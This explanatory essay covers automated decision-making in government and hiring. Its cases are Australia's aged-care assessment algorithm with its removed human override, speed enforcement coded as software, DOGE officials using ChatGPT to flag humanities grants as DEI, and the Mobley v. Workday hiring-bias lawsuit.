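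In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney says automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently and free officials for complex cases. The bill's risk assessments and register would have made it harder to introduce averaging quietly, but it is less clear that they would have ended it. Newspapers had explained the method by early 2017, and the Ombudsman investigated the scheme that year, was misled by a senior official, and recommended clearer letters and a reassessment of debts. An override would not have helped either if managers had told staff to accept averaged income. The scheme lacked someone outside the department who could suspend it entirely once the first few tribunal decisions had gone against it.

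The bill's provisions on human review resemble the right to human intervention in European data protection law. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement published with the bill, gives as its main current example an aged-care assessment tool whose results human assessors could not overrule.

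## Australia's aged-care algorithm, which assessors cannot overrule

The tool in Chaney's example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which since 1 November 2025 has determined how much public money an older Australian gets for care at home. A trained assessor still interviews the person and an official approves the result, but neither may change the funding level the software calculates, even if both believe it is clinically wrong.

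The money comes from Support at Home, a federal scheme that pays for services such as nursing and cleaning so that people can stay in their own homes. Robodebt saved the government staff time, but this scheme still needs a lot of staff time for assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that in December 2024 the government awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged-care assessments, or about A$300 million a year. However, the government no longer needs assessors to agree with the amount each person gets.

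### From an interview to a budget

An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and works through a questionnaire about their health, mobility and circumstances. Non-clinical assessors can do home support assessments and clinical assessors can do comprehensive ones, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). A complex case can take three hours. The assessor uses the questionnaire's 11 clinically validated tools as required. They include a mobility test and short scales for memory, depression and incontinence.

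One algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels. Another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a care provider's guide, lists annual budgets from November 2025 of A$10,731 at level 1 and A$78,106 at level 8. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is A$7,730 a year, which buys about an hour and a half of care a week at an assumed price of A$100 an hour.

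An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, delegates must set the level by the method in the rules, as officials explain in internal papers released under freedom of information law (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). That method is the algorithm, so a delegate who chose another level would act unlawfully.

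Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock questioned officials about this at a hearing on 1 April 2026. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out the services a person could use. If an assessor writes that the daughter who does most of the nursing is about to move abroad, the plan can take account of this, but the budget stays the same unless one of the fixed questions covers it.

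The department describes the algorithm as a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and denies that it is artificial intelligence. Such a process should be easy to publish, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but left open whether an outside expert could use it to recalculate a person's result.

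### How assessors lost the override

The tool originally had buttons for overriding a result, and the department told assessors in a May 2025 guide that they could accept or adjust the result, as the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported. A new edition of the assessment manual, issued just before the launch, withdrew this permission. Assessors may still override the tool to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. In its message about the new manual, the department told them not to override the tool to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

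Officials told the April hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to its May 2024 budget to remove the override. If so, the department was still promising assessors this power a year after ministers decided against it. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant and member of the working group behind the tool's design, regards the result as a betrayal of what the group meant to build.

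The early evidence gave little support for removing human judgment. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments in a national trial in 2023, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data. In its review, which the department has released, Taylor Fry called it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, which was outside its brief.

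The data also included little information about people with incontinence or depression. Assessors used the scales for these conditions in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, or at most about 660 people each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for using the scales, which is a reasonable explanation.

The department says more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials have also conceded that they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm and had not audited it.

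### Consistency and cost

Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told the hearing that the old system had given people with similar needs very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Under that system, assessors approved 20–25 per cent of packages at level four, the highest level, in 2024–25, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds.

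Variation on this scale is hard to defend, because regional differences in health and isolation are probably not large enough to double or triple the share of people who need the most care. However, the figures cannot show whether the generous or the strict assessors were right.

The algorithm treats people consistently only if assessors fill in the questionnaire consistently. They conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, so they cannot watch those applicants try to get out of a chair. An assessor who is not allowed to change the level can still mark an answer more severely. This could have the same effect as an override, but it leaves no record of the reason.

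The unspent A$4 billion is weaker evidence because, although some people probably had more funding than they needed, others may have been saving for a crisis or unable to find a provider with available staff. Support at Home already limits how much money people can carry over between quarters, which prevents large balances from building up no matter who or what sets their funding level.

Controlling spending is a more serious reason to forbid overrides, but its weight depends on how often assessors would use them. If they raised 5 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year from level 3 to level 4, the extra budgets would come to about A$77 million a year. At 50 per cent, the cost would be A$773 million, and the algorithm would hardly matter. Both figures are probably too high, since not every assessment leads to home support. The government could have learned the actual rate by allowing overrides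 with written reasons and counting them. At the hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

### What reviews can correct

Some of the most disturbing examples involve people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body and usually kills within a few years. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr describes someone with the disease who sought more support, but the tool recommended less. The charity MND Australia says the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine considers the algorithm not clinically robust.

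Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound. For example, if each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in 57 per cent of assessments. The share of people given the wrong level could be lower than 43 per cent, because many assessments use only some of the tools and a small error may not move anyone across a boundary. The article's more important point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people need.

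People can ask for a review of their result, and many more now do. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. If the count runs to early June 2026, that is about ten times as many per month. By then the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
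| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Of the 224 people whose decisions the department either affirmed or changed, 59 per cent had theirs changed. These figures are weak evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong, because satisfied people rarely ask for a review, and many frail people with bad results probably don't either.

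A reviewer presumably has to follow the same rules as the original delegate. If so, the obvious way to win an appeal is to show that an assessor recorded something incorrectly. Someone whose answers are all accurate, but whose funding level is still too low, has few grounds for appeal. People who received Robodebt notices could win at the tribunal because income averaging had no legal basis, whereas the law prescribes this algorithm.

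### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated systems and opening them to review, the other on auditing them.

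The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. So a year after the launch, the strongest official criticism concerned how the department ran the system, and the error rate was still unknown. The department could roughly estimate the rate by having clinicians assess a sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results, then comparing their assessments with the algorithm's.

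In an interim report in November, a Senate committee went further by calling for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring caused severe delays and pushed people into hospital or residential care too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their services.

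The algorithm's effects are difficult to separate from those of the rest of the reform. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, co-payments and higher service prices as causes of faster decline. Some of the delay also predates the new scheme. The Australian National Audit Office notes that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and that the average wait was 53.5 days.

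### An override by law or by exception

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change a result they judge clinically wrong. The bill would require decision notices to set out the tool's part in the result, and would let people assessed since 1 November 2025 demand a reassessment if they thought the algorithm had made a mistake. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate had passed the bill by early July 2026 despite Labor's opposition. To become law, the bill must also pass the lower house, where Labor has a majority.

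The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", but later promised a government mechanism for contested results. The government has since introduced specific exceptions rather than a general override. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. It then added an escalation process for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that this process lets assessors change the information that goes into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the funding level.

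Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the escalation process "a sensible approach". He also wanted independent advocates to take part, and said the government still had to clarify how people could appeal. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* dismisses the government's concessions as tinkering that does not address the central problem.

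The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Ombudsman recommended a broader power that would let delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests, but the department only "noted" that recommendation.

An exceptional-circumstances review could help someone with a rare disease or an unusual combination of needs. It would be much less useful if the algorithm underrated a common condition, such as early dementia, because thousands of similar cases would not be exceptional. A general override would let assessors correct those cases one by one, but as Yesil Science points out, it would not fix the scoring. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027. That review may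 matter more than the exceptional-circumstances reviews, provided the reviewers can test the tool's results against clinical judgment.

### From the front line to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, draws on Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how automation moves discretion. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have considerable freedom in deciding their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the details into a computer that guides or restricts the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes the cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

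The discretion then belongs to the designers, who choose which facts count and how much. Bovens and Zouridis accept that this can make the application of the law more uniform, but they worry about who controls the designers and about fairness in difficult cases.

Australian home care combines features of street-level and system-level bureaucracy. Front-line officials may still spend three hours with an applicant and can notice a fact that the designers did not foresee, but they cannot change the budget in response. Henderson's objection also suggests that "designers" is too broad a word, because people who worked on the tool wanted assessors to keep their discretion and were overruled by whoever approved the final version. When asked at the hearing who had removed the override, Pugh said only that the decision was "made by government".

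Assessors have lost authority but still carry much of the responsibility. Atkinson told senators that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. Responding to press criticism, the department said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", which The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took to mean that any mistake was the assessor's fault. Blaming the assessor is fair if they entered a wrong answer, but if every answer is right and the level is still wrong, the people to question are those who set the scoring and barred the override.

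Disability support may follow aged care. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment.

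## Turning rules into code: a speeding experiment and a chatbot's review of grants

The designers of the aged-care tool had to decide how much each answer in a long questionnaire should count. A programmer automating a speed limit also has a surprising amount to decide, even though a single number looks far easier to automate.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance ("over 50 km/h"), while a standard ("drive reasonably") requires someone to judge each case. From late 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a standard requiring a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court threw out the conviction of a man caught driving at 85 mph, because the law was too vague for drivers to know what it prohibited. The legislature restored a numerical limit the next year.

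### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Speeding is usually a strict liability offence. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that such offences require no proof that the person knew or intended anything. A program would therefore seem to need only the car's speed and the limit.

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti put a sensor in a car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave the speeds and the speed limits to 52 programmers without legal training. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a legally reviewed specification of what the program should do.

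Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs written to enforce the letter of the law generally issued far more tickets than those written to enforce its intent. The specification reduced disagreement in the third group but did not eliminate it. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), Hartzog said that turning even a simple law into code is significantly more complicated than people think.

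The experiment probably exaggerates how much real systems would differ. A police force that bought such software would presumably consult lawyers, test the program on sample drives and notice if it issued hundreds of tickets for one commute. The third group's results are more informative, because those programmers still disagreed despite having the sort of guidance an agency would provide.

### How one drive becomes 220 offences

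An invented drive shows where such differences come from. A car spends ten minutes on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and a sensor records its speed once a second. The driver does 48 km/h for three minutes, 53 km/h for two minutes, exactly 50 km/h for ten seconds, 57 km/h for 100 seconds, and 47 km/h for the rest. The car is above the limit for 220 seconds. The table assumes a fine of 50 euros per ticket.

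| How the program counts | Tickets | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 km/h | 220 | €11,000 |
| Every reading above 50 km/h, one reading every ten seconds | 22 | €1,100 |
| Every unbroken episode above 50 km/h | 2 | €100 |
| Episodes less than 30 seconds apart count as one | 1 | €50 |
| Every unbroken episode above 55 km/h | 1 | €50 |
| Every unbroken episode above 60 km/h | 0 | €0 |

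All six programs enforce the same speed limit. In the first two, the fine depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. At ten readings a second, the same drive would count as 2,200 offences.

Traffic law seldom had to settle how many offences a long stretch of speeding contains, because an officer who stops a speeding driver also ends the episode. The driver gets one ticket and slows down, at least for a while. A sensor does not stop the driver, so somebody has to decide how to count the offences.

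Police also tolerate some speeding partly because speedometers and sensors are slightly inaccurate, but they usually allow more than this inaccuracy requires. Guidance for the police in England and Wales suggests acting at 10 per cent plus 2 mph above the limit, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A programmer who writes "greater than 30" therefore enforces the limit more strictly than the police do, possibly without realising there was a choice.

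### Cameras that applied the wrong limit

A speed camera can measure a car's speed correctly and still produce a wrong result if the software compares it with the wrong limit. In December 2025, National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, disclosed a fault of this kind on roads where electronic signs change the limit according to traffic. Some cameras and signs were about ten seconds out of sync, so a camera could apply a limit that the sign no longer showed.

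National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021 out of more than 6 million, or roughly one in 2,300, and some of them never led to a penalty. Few human institutions are so accurate. However, the fault took about four years to become public, and a driver had little chance of proving it alone. The photograph showed the car, the recorded speed was correct, and hardly anyone can prove what a sign displayed at a particular second several weeks earlier. National Highways promised that affected drivers would get their money back and have the penalty points removed.

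The records made that possible, because the company could compare the times of past activations with the times the signs had changed and find people who had never complained.

### Laws that relied on missing most offenders

Correct enforcement can also cause problems if it catches every offence. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that catching offenders costs the state money, while raising a fine costs it almost nothing. A government can therefore get the same deterrence for less money by catching few people and fining them heavily. Automatic detection makes those heavy fines routine, which is Lazar's point about penalties that are certain to follow an offence.

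Penalties that accumulate show the problem more clearly. In Britain, a speeding conviction normally brings at least three points on the driving licence, and 12 points within three years normally lead to a ban of at least six months. Suppose a driver goes slightly too fast once a week and has a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught each time. Over three years, the driver has about a one-in-seven chance of getting any points. If a system caught and prosecuted every breach, the same driver would reach 12 points in the fourth week.

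Parliament presumably did not intend to ban most of the country's drivers within a month or two. It wrote the points system for people who are caught repeatedly even though each offence is unlikely to be detected, which is decent evidence that they speed often or badly. If every offence is detected, four convictions no longer distinguish a reckless driver from an ordinary one.

Hartzog, Conti, Nelson and Shay develop this objection in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). They argue that lawmakers often assume enforcement will involve leniency and discretion, so inefficient human enforcement protects people from laws that nobody meant to apply every time. They would preserve some inefficiency on purpose, for instance by keeping people involved in parts of the process that software could handle.

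### The case for small, certain fines

Deliberate inefficiency seems a roundabout remedy if the problem is that penalties are too high. A legislature could instead reduce them when it introduces automatic detection. The Italian legal reformer Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a moderate but certain punishment deters people better than a terrible one they can hope to escape.

New York City's speed cameras come fairly close to this. They issue a ticket only when a car is more than 10 mph over the limit. A camera ticket carries a $50 fine and no licence points, whereas a police officer's ticket for driving 11 to 30 mph over the limit carries points and a fine of $90 to $300. The city's transport department reported that speeding at a typical camera site had fallen by 72 per cent by December 2020.

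Studies elsewhere also suggest that cameras save lives. A 2010 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical and public health evidence, covered 35 studies of speed cameras. In the studies that measured crashes causing death or serious injury, these fell by 11 to 44 per cent near the cameras. Nearly all the results favoured cameras, but many of the studies were weak, and authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, when crashes would probably have declined anyway.

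Cameras also take away an officer's opportunity to favour some drivers. In Florida the fine for speeding jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and highway patrol officers often write down 9 mph over for a driver who was going faster. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that officers gave Black and Hispanic drivers this break less often than white drivers, which makes such leniency a poor safeguard.

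Automation does not guarantee equal treatment, though. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. Cameras treat every passing car alike, but people choose where to put them, and some neighbourhoods have more wide, fast roads than others. A flat fine also matters very little to some people, and a few drivers in New York collect hundreds of speed camera tickets a year.

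### What disobedience contributes

Another argument for leniency is that it helps laws change. In the essay *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike points out that US states could hardly have decided to legalise marijuana if nobody had ever been able to try it. Several states also prohibited gay sex until the Supreme Court struck down these laws in 2003. If the police had caught everyone who broke them, far fewer gay couples could have lived openly enough to change their neighbours' minds.

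Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel, but enormous numbers of drivers ignored it, and Congress abolished it in 1995. Legislators learned something from this disobedience that surveys might have missed.

President Ulysses Grant took the opposite view in 1869, arguing that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. Ontario's experience supports Grant, at least on the politics, but suggests that strict enforcement can get a good law repealed too. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University found in 2025 that cameras near schools had led to a 45 per cent fall in the share of drivers who sped. The provincial government still banned speed cameras that November, after the premier, Doug Ford, had called them a cash grab.

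Grant's mechanism works when a law inconveniences people with enough votes to change it. Almost everyone drives, so speeding fines soon become a political issue. But the state can fully enforce a law against the private conduct of a small, unpopular group without affecting the majority, so the people it does affect may depend on patchy enforcement for decades. The case for mild but certain penalties is therefore strong for speeding, where the breach endangers others and the public can push back, but much weaker for laws against the private conduct of unpopular minorities.

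### A chatbot and the word "DEI"

The programmers in the speeding experiment had to make a rule more precise before a computer could apply it. A language model can apply a vague standard, and in 2025 two US government employees used one to do so.

They were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut federal spending. They were reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, films and other cultural work. The administration opposed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which aim to improve the position of under-represented groups, and wanted to stop funding projects connected with DEI.

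According to the court record, Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and told the chatbot to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters.

The words "at all" worked like a speeding program's tolerance set to zero. Most work in the humanities concerns people of some nationality, religion or sex, so a reader looking for any connection will usually find one. ChatGPT even answered yes for a grant to replace the heating and air conditioning at a museum in High Point, North Carolina. Its stated reason was that better conditions for the collection would help the museum reach diverse audiences.

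DOGE staff also searched the descriptions for particular words. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a legal advocacy group's page on the case, lists "Tribal", "Immigrant", "LGBTQ" and "Gay" among the search terms, and reports no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". A keyword search is a precise rule, and anyone can see from the list what it will catch, but it can be as discriminatory as a vague standard.

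In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. A federal court later found that the government had also selected grants for their perceived connection to the Biden administration, which had awarded them. The question put to ChatGPT had nothing to do with that connection, so the chatbot's review does not account for all the terminations.

### A signature without a decision

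The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, but the court found, partly from his own sworn statements, that he was not the one who had cancelled the grants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a detailed history of one of the two lawsuits, reports that DOGE staff played an integral part in choosing the grants and shaping the terminations.

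This came to light only through a judge's orders. The government at first produced only 23 documents from the NEH to account for about 1,400 terminations. In December 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and had to include DOGE's material. The missing items included a shared spreadsheet that staff of several agencies had used as the main tool for the review. McMahon also rejected the government's objections to having NEH officials and DOGE staff questioned under oath.

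The government handed over about 3,700 documents the next month but withheld 96 as privileged. McMahon ordered it to produce those too. The chatbot gave a written explanation with each answer, which made the reasoning behind individual grants unusually easy to inspect. But these explanations helped the grantees only after a court forced the government to disclose them.

The rulings went against the government at each main stage:

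- On 25 July 2025, McMahon suspended the terminations for the scholars in the Authors Guild's proposed class action and barred the NEH from giving their money to others. The judge did not order the agency to pay them, since only a different court could do that.
- On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial and blocked the terminations permanently. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) puts the opinion at 143 pages.
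- On 6 July 2026, the government appealed. The appeals court for the region, the Second Circuit, was still considering the case in mid-November.

The court ruled in May that the government had violated freedom of speech by penalising grantees for views it associated with DEI, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by classifying grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics without a legitimate reason. It also ruled that Congress had never given DOGE the power to revoke NEH grants. This last ground would apply even if every classification had been accurate, just as a correct calculation would not have given Robodebt's designers the right to demand money without evidence.

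The Supreme Court has not ruled on the humanities grants. In a separate case on 16 November 2026, it rejected the administration's attempt to cancel research funding in California over similar policy objections, according to Political Wire's *Justices Reject Trump Over Academic Funding Cuts* (2026).

The grantees did better than the recipients of Robodebt notices in that they challenged the whole operation within weeks, and the court certified a class that included scholars who had not sued. Professional associations and lawyers supported them, and all the terminations had happened within a few days. A welfare recipient with a single debt notice had none of these advantages. Even so, scholars who expected their money in May 2025 waited a year for a final judgment in the trial court, and the appeal could still reverse it.

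### When judgment becomes cheap

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) why governments usually write rules for common situations. Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to settle the details in advance, but less work to apply, because a standard requires someone to think about each case.

Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $1 to apply, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $50 to apply. For n cases, the total costs are:

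- Rule: 100,000 + n
- Standard: 10,000 + 50n

The rule and the standard cost the same at about 1,837 cases. Beyond that, the rule is cheaper, and at a million cases it costs about $1.1 million, compared with $50 million for the standard. If a language model can apply the standard for ten cents a case, the standard costs $110,000 for a million cases and is cheaper than the rule at any number of cases. The calculation leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which may be the largest cost and usually falls on someone else.

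ChatGPT saved little reading in the NEH case. At two minutes each, 1,400 short descriptions would take one person about 47 hours, so Fox and Cavanaugh could have split the work and finished in three working days. Reading a million documents at that rate would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 17 people. An official who wants to search every grant, employee file or school syllabus in a country for some disfavoured quality no longer needs those people, and does not have to define the quality exactly.

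People who read a million files for such a purpose would also ask awkward questions, such as whether a book on the Holocaust counts as DEI, and somebody in charge would have to answer. A chatbot usually supplies its own answer, so the decision-maker can avoid defining the standard. The people affected then cannot find out what the standard was, even with the exact wording of the prompt.

Ordinary code is easier to check than a chatbot's judgment. A driver's lawyer can find the line in a speeding program that sets the tolerance, change it and see exactly which tickets disappear. ChatGPT's criterion for DEI is not written down anywhere in a form a lawyer could examine. The short explanation it gives with each answer may sound reasonable without describing what produced the answer, and the next version of the model may classify the same grant differently.

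An agency can measure this instability before it acts by asking the model the same question in several wordings and having subject experts independently classify a sample of the same documents. If the model labels a grant "DEI" under one wording but not another, the agency has no settled standard to enforce and should write a definition before it cancels anything. Writing one would require some of the work that the programmers in the speeding experiment had to do, including the uncomfortable choice of where to draw the line.

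## Hiring software shared by many employers

The chatbot's review of humanities grants affected the grantees of one agency. Hiring software can affect far more people, because hundreds of employers may buy it from the same supplier. A single mistake in the software can then hurt an applicant's chances at many companies.

Employers buy this software because recruiters don't have time to read every application. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,404 applications per vacancy in its data. At two minutes per application, a recruiter would need about 80 hours to read them all. Software can score them in minutes, so the recruiter can read only the highest-scoring ones.

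Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy it. The danger for applicants is systemic exclusion, or rejection by every employer in a field. Scale matters here because no single employer could shut an applicant out of the whole field.

### Mobley v. Workday

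In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a US company whose software employers use to manage job applications. He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

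Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The case rests mainly on disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it had not been considering Mobley for a job of its own. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the decision. At that stage Mobley only had to make a plausible case, so the ruling did not establish that Workday had acted as an agent or discriminated against anyone.

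On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, which allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants. According to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, applicants could choose to join if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, when they were at least 40. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to another. But Lin accepted that Mobley had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's recommendation system, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The common injury was being denied the chance to compete on equal terms, so the applicants' differing qualifications did not matter yet.

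Workday told the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and speculated that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in the order that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

Just over 15,000 people had joined the case by late 2026. If 100 million were eligible, that is about one in 6,700. Many applicants probably never heard of the case, and those who did could not easily tell whether it concerned them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that publishing Workday's customer list might harm the company, so its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* proposed that applicants themselves type in the employers' names.

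The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits can still rely on the doctrine, but Workday argued in January 2026 that under the age discrimination law the doctrine protects only employees, not applicants. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken that view. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

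### Workday's defence

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. A class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so this one could cover millions of people who have never heard of Mobley. On 10 November Workday asked the court to refuse the class action and to break up the existing age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

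Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings of Workday, which calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Workday argues that the employers' own staff choose which applicants to turn down, so a court would have to examine each job separately to judge whether the company had acted as an agent. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a CV with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

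Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. This is a serious objection, because an employer can use Workday just to collect applications, so the 1.1 billion rejections can't be counted as 1.1 billion automated decisions.

Workday also makes the weaker argument that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their statements would look much alike whether or not the software discriminated. A useful comparison would need success rates for all applicants, by age, with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company does not include it.

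Whether the recruiters made the decisions depends on how they used the scores. A recruiter who reads all 2,404 applications and treats the score as one opinion makes the decision. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, the software has effectively rejected the other 2,354 applicants, even though a human chose the final candidate and could have read further. Judging this separately for each job would be more precise, but few rejected applicants could afford to sue over one job, and none could show from a single rejection that something had gone wrong across hundreds of employers.

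### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Mobley can sue because he says the software disadvantages groups that the law protects. Software could also reject the same person everywhere for a reason unconnected with any such group. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this can be wrong too, although the same rejection by one employer need not be. Their argument has five steps:

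1. A hiring rule is arbitrary if it does not serve the employer's own aims. An example is interviewing only people with purple shoelaces.
2. One employer's arbitrary rule does not, in itself, wrong the people it rejects, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone for their race does wrong them, but arbitrariness is not the reason.
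3. A thousand hiring managers have a thousand sets of quirks, so a person whom one rejects can try another. Shared software replaces these with one set.
4. Exclusion from much of an important field, such as employment or credit, severely limits a person's life and therefore needs a justification.
5. An arbitrary rule has no justification to offer. A rule that helps employers has one, but it may be too weak to justify such serious harm.

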